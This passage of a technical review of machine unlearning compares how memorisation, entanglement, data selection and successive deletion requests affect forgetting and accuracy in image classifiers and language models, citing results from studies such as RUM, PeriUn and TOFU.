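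Retraining shows the effect of exact deletion. The retrained reference correctly classified 99.7% of the low-memorisation forget set, 73.6% of the middle one and 23.4% of the high one. Its test accuracy was 84.3%, 83.0% and 83.0% respectively, compared with 84.4% for the original model. Removing even the 3,000 most memorised images lowered test accuracy by only 1.4 points, which is within the uncertainty of three runs.

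The next table shows Tug of War scores for the approximate methods, where 1 is a perfect match with the reference. The last two columns show how far test accuracy fell below the reference, and a negative number means accuracy was higher.

| Method | Tug of War, low memorisation | Middle | High | Test accuracy lost, low (points) | Test accuracy lost, high (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.988 | 0.723 | 0.231 | −0.1 | −1.4 |
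| Gradient ascent | 0.938 | 0.738 | 0.325 | 4.9 | 8.1 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.965 | 0.831 | 0.661 | 2.0 | 7.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.933 | 0.884 | 0.760 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| SCRUB | 0.988 | 0.923 | 0.780 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| SalUn | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.886 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Random relabelling | 0.709 | 0.548 | 0.877 | 9.9 | 6.6 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that unlearning is harder for most methods when the forget set is more memorised. For the least memorised images, leaving the original model unchanged worked as well as the best method, because the original and retrained models make nearly the same predictions on them.

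Removing data that is harder to unlearn does not always reduce test accuracy more. Gradient ascent and NegGrad+ lost more test accuracy on the highly memorised set, but fine-tuning lost less, even though its Tug of War score was worse. Its score fell because it still classified 45.8% of the forget set correctly, about twice the reference's 23.4%. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that models usually learn atypical examples late in training, so removing them may take more steps, which may harm the retain set. The results for the two ascent methods fit this explanation, but those for fine-tuning and SalUn do not. With only a few runs per method, many of these differences in test accuracy are smaller than their margins of error.

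SalUn and random relabelling did best on the highly memorised images. On the low-memorisation set, SalUn reduced forget accuracy to 81.3%, although the retrained reference model classifies almost all of those images correctly. Relabelling makes a model give wrong answers on everything in the forget set, which suits memorised examples but over-unlearns typical ones. The pattern did not hold on CIFAR-100 with a 50-layer network, where SalUn scored 0.964 on the low-memorisation set and 0.538 on the high-memorisation set, and random relabelling also did worst on highly memorised images.

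Other studies appear to contradict the main finding. Chen and colleagues conclude that high-risk images are easier to forget, because accuracy on them falls further and the model takes longer to relearn them. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a theoretical analysis and small experiments. In the experiments, adding more noise to the training inputs increased memorisation, and loss on the forget set then rose faster during unlearning. The paper argues that a model which memorises settles into a less stable solution, so a few steps can move it away.

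The studies disagree mainly because they measure difficulty differently. On the low-memorisation set, gradient ascent reduced forget accuracy by 0.8 points, where a reduction of 0.3 would have matched retraining. On the high-memorisation set, it reduced forget accuracy by 14.9 points, where matching retraining would have required 76.6. Memorised examples therefore look easier to forget when difficulty is measured by the drop in accuracy, but harder when it is measured by the remaining gap to retraining.

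### Entanglement between what goes and what stays

The second factor that Zhao and colleagues studied is entanglement, the degree to which the network represents the forget set and the retain set in the same way. They measure it on embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network produces for each image just before its final classification layer. Write φᵢ for the embedding of image i, μ_R and μ_F for the average embeddings of the retain and forget sets, and μ for the average over all training images. The entanglement score is

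ES = [mean of (φᵢ − μ_R)² over R + mean of (φⱼ − μ_F)² over F] / {½ × [(μ_R − μ)² + (μ_F − μ)²]}

The numerator measures how spread out each set is, and the denominator measures how far apart their centres are. Suppose each embedding is a single number, both sets have a variance of 1, and the retain set is so large that its mean is almost equal to the overall mean. If the forget set's mean is 2 units away from the overall mean, the score is 2 / (½ × 4) = 1. If it is 0.2 units away, the score is 2 / (½ × 0.04) = 100, and the two sets almost completely overlap.

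Zhao and colleagues could not choose an entanglement score directly, so they ranked images by their distance from the overall mean and took forget sets of 3,000 images from different parts of the ranking. On CIFAR-10, the sets had scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Every method did worse on the most entangled set than on the least entangled one. On the Tug of War measure, SCRUB fell only from 0.944 on the least entangled set to 0.920 on the most entangled, while gradient ascent fell from 0.929 to 0.766 and random relabelling from 0.767 to 0.443.

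They suggest that relabelling performs poorly because it also affects neighbouring images. If a deleted cat and a retained cat have nearly the same embedding, training the network to call the first one a truck will make it call the second one a truck too. This fits random relabelling, whose retain accuracy was 91.9% on the most entangled set, although it was already down to 95.4% on the least entangled one. But SalUn's retain accuracy on the most entangled set was 99.97%. It scored badly because it classified only 40.7% of the forget set correctly, compared with 77.3% for the reference.

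Zhao and colleagues' entanglement experiment also varies memorisation, although they treat the two as distinct and point out that all three of their memorisation-based forget sets were highly entangled. Between the least and most entangled sets, the average memorisation score rose from 0.084 to 0.390, so the retrained reference got fewer of the deleted images right. The original model's score fell from 0.944 to 0.759 over the same range. That model had undergone no unlearning that could damage the retain set, so entanglement is not the whole reason for the lower scores.

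Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, varied the model while keeping the data and the unlearning methods fixed. They trained six language models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology articles as the forget set. In each model, they used a technique that directs what the model learns from biology articles into a small group of weights for a different share of the training steps, from none to all. The larger the share, the more the model's representations of biology separated from those of other subjects.

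Wybitul and colleagues then compared the harm to retained knowledge at the same level of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology. The harm was about four times less in the least entangled models than in the most entangled one under two unlearning methods, a weighted form of gradient ascent with a retain term and a method that scrambles internal representations. Under a third, which pushes the weights away from their starting values, the harm was 1.3 times less and the margins of error overlapped. The special training may have changed other properties of the models, as they acknowledge. Still, this is much more direct evidence that entanglement increases collateral damage, and it concerns utility alone, so differences in memorisation between forget sets cannot explain it.

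Entanglement within the forget set also affects the result. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) measured how strongly facts in language models connect to one another. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more often, and the correlation between connectedness and recall averaged between 0.39 and 0.51. After gradient ascent with a term that keeps other predictions stable, the correlation was negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, between −0.14 and −0.25. The proposed explanation is that many facts in the forget set share the same weights, so gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly. A different unlearning method weakened the correlation without reversing it, so the effect depends on the update as well as on the facts. If the proposed explanation is right, it would also help explain the damage in Ma and colleagues, where a few images depend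 on weights that much of the dataset uses.

### Unlearning only the examples that retraining would change

If retraining hardly changes the predictions on most deleted examples, an operator might skip unlearning those examples. In *PeriUn*, Yoo, Han and colleagues compared original and retrained models on random forget sets of 3,000 images. Most of the predictions that changed from right to wrong were for images near the boundaries between classes, where the original model had been less confident. Their method applies an existing unlearning procedure only to the images in the forget set on which the model is least confident.

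The benefit was large for relabelling methods. On CIFAR-100, using only part of the forget set raised random relabelling's Tug of War score from 0.593 to 0.957. For SalUn with a 16-layer network on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the score rose from 0.740 to 0.961. Most of that gain came from less over-unlearning of the forget set. Test accuracy rose by only 1.3 points, to 59.3%, compared with 60.3% after retraining.

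Gradient ascent gained almost nothing, with changes of less than 0.002 in all four set-ups, apparently because it removed too little for a smaller forget set to help. In Yoo and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, using it with the full forget set left forget accuracy at 99.9% and test accuracy at 76.2%, almost the same as in the original model. They suggest a more complex explanation, that gradient ascent disturbs the whole feature space, so choosing examples carefully makes little difference.

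The best share of the forget set to unlearn also varies by dataset. Among the shares tested with SalUn, the best was 10% on CIFAR-10, 30% on CIFAR-100 and 50% on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, cutting the share from 30% to 10% lowered the score from 0.978 to 0.841, below the 0.946 that SalUn reached with the whole forget set.

This approach raises a privacy question because, with a share of 30%, the procedure never acts directly on 2,100 of the 3,000 deleted images. In the membership test on CIFAR-100, the attacker classified 46.1% of the forget set as unseen after retraining, but only 33.8% after SalUn with the reduced set. Some deleted images still looked more like training data than they should, even though accuracy closely matched the reference. An operator who has promised to erase each person's data would need stronger evidence before skipping most of the requests.

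### Splitting a forget set by difficulty

Zhao and colleagues propose the Refined-Unlearning Meta-algorithm (RUM) for forget sets that mix typical and memorised examples. RUM divides the forget set into groups of examples with similar memorisation scores and unlearns the groups one after another, each time starting from the model that the previous step produced. Groups that have not yet been unlearned count as part of the retain set. The operator can use the same unlearning method for every group or choose a different one for each.

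To test it, they built a forget set of 3,000 images, 1,000 each with low, middling and high scores. They compared a single pass over the whole set with three passes, one for each score group. As a control, they made three passes over random groups of the same size, which separates the effect of sorting from that of unlearning in several steps.

| Method and dataset | Tug of War, single pass | Three random groups | Three sorted groups | Test accuracy, single pass (%) | Test accuracy, sorted groups (%) |
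|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, CIFAR-10 | 0.849 | 0.712 | 0.937 | 79.28 | 83.23 |
| NegGrad+, CIFAR-10 | 0.802 | 0.632 | 0.879 | 77.34 | 77.06 |
| SalUn, CIFAR-10 | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.887 | 80.37 | 77.86 |
| Fine-tuning, CIFAR-100 | 0.734 | 0.589 | 0.784 | 70.74 | 63.09 |
| NegGrad+, CIFAR-100 | 0.861 | 0.613 | 0.921 | 70.97 | 68.82 |
| SalUn, CIFAR-100 | 0.545 | 0.538 | 0.614 | 66.33 | 55.61 |

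Sorting the data improved the Tug of War score every time, while random groups scored lower than a single pass. Several passes can therefore work better than one, but only if the operator divides the data sensibly. The random groups scored poorly mainly because the methods failed to forget. After three random passes with NegGrad+ on CIFAR-10, the model still classified 99.6% of the forget set correctly, compared with 64.2% for the retrained reference.

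The gains in the overall score did not generally come from better utility, since test accuracy was lower with sorted groups than with a single pass in five of the six rows. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 lost another 7.7 points, but its score rose because forget accuracy fell from 76.4% to 61.8%, closer to the reference's 52.0%. L1-sparse improved on both measures on both datasets. Sorting alone is not a reliable remedy for an operator mainly concerned with accuracy.

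Choosing a method for each group worked better. On CIFAR-10, the best combination left the low-memorisation images alone and used fine-tuning on the middle group and SalUn on the highly memorised group. It scored 0.965, and its test accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 83.9% for retraining. On CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ was the best method for all three groups, so choosing separately brought no further gain.

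The order of the groups made little difference to the Tug of War score but could affect privacy. With SalUn on CIFAR-10, going from low to high memorisation gave a membership result within 0.03 of retraining, while the reverse order gave a result that differed by 0.22. With NegGrad+ on CIFAR-100, the reverse order came closer to retraining, with a gap of 0.02 instead of 0.06.

Chen and colleagues recommend unlearning hard examples before easy ones. They define hard examples as those with a low loss, which are generally the typical, less memorised ones, so they start with the same kind of data as Zhao and colleagues mostly did, although the two orders sound opposite. When Chen and colleagues used gradient ascent to unlearn whole classes, their order raised the Tug of War score from 0.85 to 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.64 to 0.72 on CIFAR-100. The gains were smaller for random forget sets, which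 vary less in difficulty.

Part of the benefit comes from later steps undoing earlier ones. SalUn first lowered accuracy on the low-memorisation images too far, and the steps on the other two groups raised it again. This recovery brought the model closer to the retrained reference, which also gets those images right. The same recovery on highly memorised images would mean that the model had not forgotten them.

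Sorting requires an estimate of difficulty before unlearning begins. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) objects that much of the work on image classifiers identifies difficult examples only afterwards, for instance by counting how many unlearning steps they needed. Memorisation scores can be calculated beforehand, but they require a great deal of computation because they compare many models trained with and without each example. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) criticises RUM for requiring this much computation.

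Zhao and colleagues offer a substitute that is faster to compute: the model's average confidence in the correct label over all the epochs of the original training. Its rank correlation with the memorisation score was −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100, so low confidence is a good sign of high memorisation. Recording it took about 17% as long as retraining the model once on CIFAR-10, and about 8% as long on CIFAR-100. Sorting by it also raised the Tug of War score for most methods, but SalUn's score on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.859 with a single pass to 0.737.

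An operator who did not record confidence during training could follow Yoo and colleagues, who rank examples by the finished model's confidence alone. Either ranking is most useful when the operator has many deletions to sort at once. If requests arrive one at a time, the operator would have to group them first.

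## What happens to image classifiers over successive requests

When each round brings new images to delete, some unlearning methods destroy a classifier's accuracy within three rounds, while others keep it steady for ten. The experiments differ in what they delete (random images, whole classes or all the pictures of particular people), which affects how to interpret their results.

### One percent of the images at a time

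In an early test in 2024, Grimes and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs and then deleted a random 1% of the training images in every round. They used the same sequence of forget sets to test fine-tuning, random relabelling, BadTeach, SCRUB, SSD, and SSD followed by fine-tuning, with retraining and an untouched network as controls. For each method, they ran 100 trials to search for settings that gave high validation accuracy and left a simple membership attack no better than chance.

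BadTeach's accuracy quickly fell to 10%, the level of random guessing on this dataset. This is consistent with its design, since its student copies any errors in the last altered model. The other methods kept their accuracy, and some improved. The improvement may be a side effect of stopping the initial training after only 30 epochs, since methods that train on retained images also continue that training.

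Grimes and colleagues call these results preliminary and show them only as a graph of test accuracy, so it is unclear which of the stable methods had forgotten anything.

### Three rounds of classes and people

Park and colleagues measured forgetting as well as accuracy. In each round, they deleted three whole classes from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and from a larger ResNet-50 trained on VGGFace2. On MUFAC, where the task is to judge age, they deleted 20 individuals per round from a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. Each method that trains the network ran for ten epochs per round.

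The comparison includes boundary shrinking, which relabels each deleted image with the nearest incorrect class and trains on the result, and SAFER, the paper's own method for sequences of requests. The table shows test accuracy on the remaining people in VGGFace2 and on all test photographs in MUFAC.

| Method | VGGFace2, round 1 (%) | Round 2 | Round 3 | MUFAC, round 1 (%) | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
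| Retraining | 96.66 | 96.81 | 96.67 | 67.02 | 66.91 | 66.95 |
| SCRUB | 95.30 | 95.26 | 95.42 | 69.48 | 69.30 | 69.33 |
| SAFER | 94.90 | 95.25 | 95.53 | 68.88 | 67.95 | 67.51 |
| SalUn | 94.05 | 93.07 | 92.83 | 64.03 | 64.30 | 64.21 |
| Fine-tuning | 95.39 | 84.89 | 85.04 | 68.24 | 68.17 | 68.61 |
| Gradient ascent | 88.91 | 89.48 | 90.69 | 45.48 | 23.29 | 18.22 |
| Boundary shrinking | 85.15 | 68.65 | 40.69 | 43.75 | 27.08 | 19.19 |
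| SSD | 85.49 | 23.22 | 1.98 | 44.46 | 44.62 | 44.48 |

Accuracy after one round was a poor guide to accuracy after three, so a benchmark that stopped after one request would have ranked several methods wrongly. On VGGFace2, the accuracies of SSD, boundary shrinking and gradient ascent were within four points of one another after the first round, but they ended at about 2%, 41% and 91%. Fine-tuning and SCRUB both started at about 95%, but fine-tuning lost ten points in the second round while SCRUB lost none.

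The losses from boundary shrinking also grew, from 16.5 points in the second round to 28 in the third, so extrapolating from the first loss would have underestimated the decline.

On MUFAC, gradient ascent ended at 18.22% accuracy in all three runs, even though each run deleted different people. Such an exact match is unlikely unless the networks had stopped distinguishing between photographs. Most likely, all three put every face in the same age group, and 18.22% of the test photographs belong to that group.

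Losses on CIFAR-100 were mostly smaller. Accuracy with boundary shrinking fell from 63.22% to 51.72% over the three rounds, while the retrained reference stayed near 77%. Gradient ascent was 12 points below the reference after the first round and about 13 below after the third, so nearly all of the gap appeared in the first round. SCRUB finished at 78.03%, slightly above the reference.

Some of the stable results reflect a failure to forget. Gradient ascent held its accuracy on VGGFace2, but by the third round the model recognised 93.17% of the test images of people deleted earlier. After SCRUB's first round on MUFAC, the model correctly classified 76.53% of the newly deleted photographs, close to the reference's 73.69%. In the next two rounds, it correctly classified 99.60% and 100% of the photographs newly deleted in each round, so SCRUB had practically stopped removing anything. Shi and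 colleagues also found that forgetting can weaken or reverse while accuracy stays stable.

Park and colleagues extended the MUFAC experiment to five rounds because SAFER's Tug of War score had been falling. The score stayed above 0.8 and did not keep declining after the third round.

### Nine of ten classes, one after another

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) tested a longer sequence of deletions in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*. They trained a small network with five convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, then deleted one class per round, from airplanes to ships, until only trucks remained.

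The paper's own method, DAMP, edits the weights without any training. At each layer, it averages the network's internal representations of each class. It then finds the part of the deleted class's average that no combination of the retained classes' averages can reproduce, and makes the next layer less sensitive to that direction. The edits are weaker in early layers, which detect features that many classes share.

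The next table gives accuracy on the remaining classes after selected rounds. The last column gives accuracy on all nine deleted classes at the end.

| Method | Round 1 (%) | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 7 | Round 9 | Deleted classes, round 9 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 89.2 | 90.1 | 95.0 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| DAMP | 89.5 | 90.6 | 96.0 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning with a new final layer | 88.6 | 90.3 | 96.1 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
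| Output masking | 89.5 | 90.9 | 96.5 | 98.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Random relabelling | 89.5 | 89.5 | 91.8 | 92.8 | 95.3 | 78.0 |
| SalUn | 89.5 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 93.1 | 94.8 | 78.1 |
| SSD | 86.4 | 72.9 | 81.0 | 70.9 | 56.0 | 54.3 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 43.5 | 30.3 | 37.5 | 33.4 | 1.5 | 17.6 |

The retrained model's accuracy rises as classes are removed. By the ninth round only one class remains, so a model that always predicts it scores 100%. SalUn's accuracy rose by more than five points over the sequence but finished more than five points below the retrained model's.

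That gap comes from incomplete forgetting. In the last round every retained test image shows a truck, so the 5.2% that SalUn misclassified are trucks that it assigned to deleted classes. SalUn still recognised eight of the nine deleted classes well. It classified no ships correctly in the round that deleted them, so its average accuracy of 78.1% over the nine classes implies an average of about 88% on the other eight. Random relabelling shows the same pattern.

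This recovery is much larger than in the experiments of Park and colleagues, where SalUn's accuracy on previously deleted classes reached about 17% on CIFAR-100 and at most 38% on VGGFace2. The reason for the near-complete recovery is unclear. Restarting each round from the original network would produce a similar recovery, but SSD's results suggest that the rounds built on one another, because SSD still recognised no airplanes after the second round, which deleted cars.

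Hatami and colleagues also report a combined score. Their figures show that it is retain accuracy multiplied by the model's error rate on the most recently deleted class. The score excludes classes deleted earlier, so SalUn receives 94.8 in the final round.

In whole-class experiments, a method can achieve high retain accuracy and zero accuracy on deleted classes without removing any information from the network. Output masking, for example, changes no weights and only prevents the network from answering with a deleted class, yet its accuracy is at least as high as the reference's in every round. Hatami and colleagues therefore examined internal representations and found that DAMP left less trace of a deleted class than several other methods did. They did this only for single deletions, not for the nine-round sequence.

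Gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the remaining classes to 43.5% in the first round, even though it also trained on retained data. Its loss, L(R, θ) − 0.1 × L(F, θ), gave the retain set ten times the weight of the forget set (λ = 10 in the shared objective). A fixed weight does not guarantee that accuracy on the remaining classes will be preserved, because the forget loss is unbounded and can eventually outweigh the retain term.

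These results come from one small network and one order of deletion. In separate tests that deleted a single CIFAR-10 class, SalUn kept 90.63% accuracy on the other classes with the small network but only 63.96% with ResNet-18, so SalUn's stable retain accuracy over nine rounds may not hold for other networks.

### The same method with and without retained data

*AMUN* tests the effect of access to the retain set more directly. Its experiment uses ResNet-18 and five successive requests, each to delete 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images. For each deleted image, the method searches for a very slightly altered copy that the model misclassifies, then trains the model on the copy with that wrong label. Because the model already gives the copy this label, the training mainly lowers its confidence on the original image and has little effect on other predictions.

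Without the retain set, accuracy on both retained and test images fell as requests accumulated. The paper attributes this to each round using only 1,000 images and their altered copies, so nothing reinforces what the model learned from the other images. It does not give the size of the decline, because its graphs of the sequence plot the success of a membership attack. It does report test accuracy after a single request to delete 5,000 images, which was 91.67% without the retain set and 93.45% with it, compared with 94.33% after retraining.

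The paper describes no such fall in accuracy when the model also trained on the retain set, but later requests were still harder to satisfy. Images deleted in the fifth round had been in the retain set for the first four, and the model had trained on them again each time, so by then it was more confident about them. Training on retained data protects accuracy, but it also strengthens the model's memory of examples that people may later ask to remove.

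The experiment compares making the altered copies in each round, using the current model, with making them all in advance, using the original model. The second approach is faster when requests come in. Fresh copies gave slightly better forgetting, because each round moves the boundaries between classes and older copies no longer lie just across them. Both approaches produced more effective forgetting than the other methods tested.

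*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025), the source of the five-request experiment, also reports that other methods did much worse without retained data, even for a single request. After gradient ascent was used to delete 5,000 images, the model's test accuracy was 5.09%, worse than guessing. Random relabelling, boundary shrinking and SalUn kept test accuracy at about 94.5%, but their models still classified every deleted image correctly, while the retrained model classified 94.49% of them correctly. The search for good settings found only ones that wrecked the model or barely changed it.

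Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny argues that the difficulty comes from the goal of making the model misclassify deleted images. Randomly chosen deleted images come from the same distribution as the rest, so a model forced to get them wrong cannot be expected to stay accurate on similar images. Methods that try to force these errors need small steps and early stopping.

### Sequences with little or no decline

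In several recent experiments, repeated unlearning caused almost no accumulated damage. *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026) tests eight successive requests to delete 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each, 16% of the training data in total. After the eighth, accuracy on retained images was above 99.5% and the Tug of War score was close to 0.965. The method estimates in advance what the model should predict on deleted examples and reuses those estimates for every request. In one of its two versions, making the estimates took so long that handling all eight requests was slower than retraining after each one.

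*CATA* (2026) removes classes one after another from ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and reports no significant loss of utility over longer sequences.

*Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou, 2026) conflicts most clearly with the earlier results. NegGrad+ showed little or no accumulated loss on CIFAR-100 in runs of five and ten rounds, even though it has the same two-part objective as the method that collapsed in the first round for Hatami and colleagues.

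Several differences could explain this. Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou used NegGrad+ within RUM, which sorts each forget set by memorisation and removes it in three steps. They also deleted individual examples instead of whole classes, and used transformers pretrained on other data before training on CIFAR-100.

The type of network probably matters too. When Hatami and colleagues deleted a single CIFAR-10 class with their version of gradient ascent, ResNet-18's accuracy on the other classes was 59.08%, far below the 85.96% of its retrained reference. A vision transformer scored 80.29%, above its reference of 76.88%. But they adjusted settings for some networks and datasets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the architecture.

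Transformers can also fail, as gradient ascent destroyed one on MUFAC. Park and colleagues had trained that network from scratch, and they used gradient ascent without a retain term. Combining a retain term with a pretrained network seems a plausible reason for the stable results, but nobody has varied these factors one at a time over a sequence of requests.

### What predicts decline

The methods in Park and colleagues' experiments divide most clearly by whether they train on retained images. SSD, boundary shrinking and gradient ascent do not, and after three rounds their accuracy was between 6 and 95 points below that of the retrained reference. Accuracy was measured on the remaining classes for CIFAR-100 and VGGFace2 and on all test photographs for MUFAC. SCRUB, SalUn, fine-tuning and SAFER do train on retained images, and none of them finished more than 12 points below the reference.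 *AMUN* reports a similar pattern for a single method tested with and without retained data. However, BadTeach and the weighted form of gradient ascent show that retained data alone is not enough to preserve accuracy.

The damage also depends on how aggressively the method unlearns. On MUFAC, boundary shrinking reduced accuracy on the newly deleted photographs to 29.66% in the first round, compared with 73.69% for the reference. SalUn reduced it further, to 21.33%, but its test accuracy stayed at about 64% because it also trained on retained photographs. Over-unlearning seems to be most destructive when nothing in the procedure repairs its side effects. A method that unlearns very little will look stable, as SCRUB did in the last two rounds on MUFAC.

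The unit of deletion, random images or a whole class, may explain why SSD stayed accurate in the experiment by Grimes and colleagues but lost accuracy in those by Park and colleagues on VGGFace2 and Hatami and colleagues on CIFAR-10. Deleting random images requires little change to the model, because a model retrained without them still classifies most of them correctly, whereas deleting a class requires reducing accuracy on it to zero. This is only a likely explanation, because the three experiments also used different networks and settings, and Park and colleagues changed the dataset and the network whenever they changed the unit of deletion.

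Unlearning settings that suit one round may not suit the next. Fine-tuning on VGGFace2 is a possible example, because Park and colleagues chose its settings in the first round and kept them. In that round, the model still recognised 7.84% of the test images of newly deleted people and kept 95.39% accuracy on the others. In the second, the same settings removed the newly deleted people completely but lowered accuracy on the others by ten points. Either the altered network had become more sensitive to the same training or the second group of people was easier to remove.

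*AMUN* has a different mismatch, since it uses settings tuned for deleting 5,000 images at once to handle requests to delete 1,000. None of these studies retunes every method in every round, which would show how much of the decline comes from fixed settings and how much from the accumulated changes to the network.

### How many rounds the studies run

Most experiments test short sequences of unlearning requests. Park and colleagues ran three rounds in their main experiments, and *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* ran four, removing two of 200 classes each time. *AMUN* ran five. Shi and colleagues ran 20, and Shen and colleagues ran 40 in their retraining experiment. An operator who handled one batch of requests a week would exceed five rounds in little more than a month.

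Short sequences can miss a late decline. For SSD in the experiment by Hatami and colleagues, the gap between retain accuracy and the retrained reference was as follows:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points below the reference | 2.8 | 17.9 | 17.2 | 16.8 | 14.0 | 19.2 | 26.2 | 33.8 | 44.0 |

The gap narrowed slightly from the second round to the fifth, then tripled over the next four. Part of this increase may be specific to the experiment's design, because the deletions had removed most of the classes by then. Even so, a study that ended at the fifth round would have found one early loss followed by stability, so a stable gap over five rounds is weak evidence about the gap at the tenth.

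## What happens to language models over successive requests

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from a large collection of text. Its operator may want it to forget a person's private details, a copyrighted book or a dangerous technique. Researchers have tested successive unlearning requests on models with roughly one to seven billion parameters. As with image classifiers, some methods that work for one request have ruined the model by the fifth.

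### What changes with language models

An unlearning request for a language model usually targets a fact, an author or a topic, whereas a request for an image classifier lists particular training pictures. The target may appear in many documents in different words. Researchers represent the target with a forget set of passages or of questions and answers. A model that no longer gives the answers in the forget set may still give them when someone rewords the questions.

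A language model's utility is also broader, since the same model may answer science questions, summarise contracts and write code. Forgetting one subject can damage its performance on any of the others, so researchers test it on several unrelated sets of questions.

The operator rarely has all the original training data, and permission to use parts of it may expire. In *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of limited data. They made LLaMA2-7B forget four subjects from ScienceQA, a collection of science questions, one after another, and varied how many of about 5,000 related questions the unlearning methods could use as a retain set. With only 5% of them, about 250, every method lost significant accuracy on the retained material. Replacing 90% of the questions with general commonsense ones was also harmful, so easily found data is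 a poor substitute for data close to the deleted subject.

Retraining a model to serve as a reference is usually impractical too. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million. Without a reference, it is hard to know how far forgetting should go. Lu and colleagues could retrain a smaller model. When asked about a forgotten author's book, the retrained model gave a plausible made-up title, while a collapsed model repeated the word "keen". The original model assigned the gibberish a lower probability than the made-up title, so a method that aims only for unlikely responses will favor the gibberish. Lu and colleagues' method, DareU, trains the model to give answers that a classifier does not attribute to the owner of the deleted data.

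### The TOFU benchmark

Most of the sequential experiments use TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, 20 for each, which Pratyush Maini and colleagues introduced in 2024. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to remove what it learned about some of the authors. Because the authors do not exist, the model cannot have learned about them anywhere else. Researchers can also fine-tune a second copy on only the remaining authors, which takes little compute, and compare the unlearned model with it. However, the model learned these facts in a short final stage of training, so they may be easier or harder to remove than facts from the original training.

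The results below use two measures of forgetting. Forget ROUGE is ROUGE-L recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer. Exact memorisation is how often the model's top prediction for the next token is right when it is given the correct answer up to that point. Neither should necessarily fall to zero, because a model that was never trained on text about an author can still predict much of a sentence from its grammar.

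TOFU's usual utility score is a harmonic mean, which falls sharply if any component does. In one common version, it combines three measures on each of three sets of questions, which cover the retained authors, real authors and general facts. If eight of the nine values are 0.6 and the other is 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.53 but the harmonic mean is 0.08. A score near zero therefore means that the model failed badly on at least one measure, though perhaps not on all.

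### Early evidence from science questions

In their main ScienceQA experiment, Gao and colleagues deleted biology, physics, chemistry and economics in turn. They measured utility on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, and OpenbookQA, which tests elementary science. Two of the methods sharply reduced accuracy after the first request. Accuracy declined more slowly with PO, which trains the model to give randomly chosen answers to the forgotten questions, and SOPO, which does the same with a second-order optimizer. By the fourth request, these methods' accuracy had still fallen by 20% on CommonsenseQA and 30% on OpenbookQA.

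Accuracy fell much less when Gao and colleagues combined the same four subjects into two requests. After the second, accuracy was 75.0% on CommonsenseQA and 75.6% on OpenbookQA with PO, and 76.0% and 77.0% with SOPO. These scores are at most 4.4 points below those of O³, the paper's own method, whose accuracy barely changed. O³ leaves the original weights alone and adds a small removable set of weights, which it applies when a detector classifies a question as similar to forgotten data. But the two experiments had different target levels of forgetting, so weaker unlearning could explain part of the difference.

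Results on TOFU suggest that the number of requests matters more than the amount of data. In one experiment, SOPO handled three requests covering 40, 200 and 400 questions and finished with 84.2% accuracy on general facts. In another, it handled five requests of only 40 questions each and finished with 76.5%. Over those five requests, forgetting weakened even as the loss of utility grew. Accuracy on the questions to be forgotten was 24.4% in the first round and 54.2% in the fifth.

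### The same deletions in sequence and separately

In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared two conditions while controlling for the level of forgetting. In one, five TOFU requests, each covering different authors, were applied in sequence, with each starting from the model left by the previous request. In the other, every request started from the original model. Both conditions used negative preference optimization (NPO), a form of gradient ascent that weakens as the model forgets, together with a retain term. The researchers tuned the learning rates, which set the size of each update, so that forget ROUGE was similar in both conditions.

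Wuerkaixi and colleagues found that unlearning requests reduced utility more in sequence than separately, and that the extra loss grew with each request. They also compared the sequence with joint unlearning, in which the model forgets all the authors requested so far at once. At similar ROUGE scores on the forget set, utility fell steeply in the sequence but only mildly as they added authors to the joint request. They describe joint unlearning as unrealistic because the data from earlier requests should be gone.

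They attribute the extra loss to what they call cascading degradation. Requests often concern similar material, so removing what the model knows about one author also removes some of what it knows about the next. Before each later request, the model was already much less likely than it originally was to give the correct answers about the new authors. A full-strength update then removes more than necessary. They distinguish this from accumulative decline, in which each request adds its own loss to the total.

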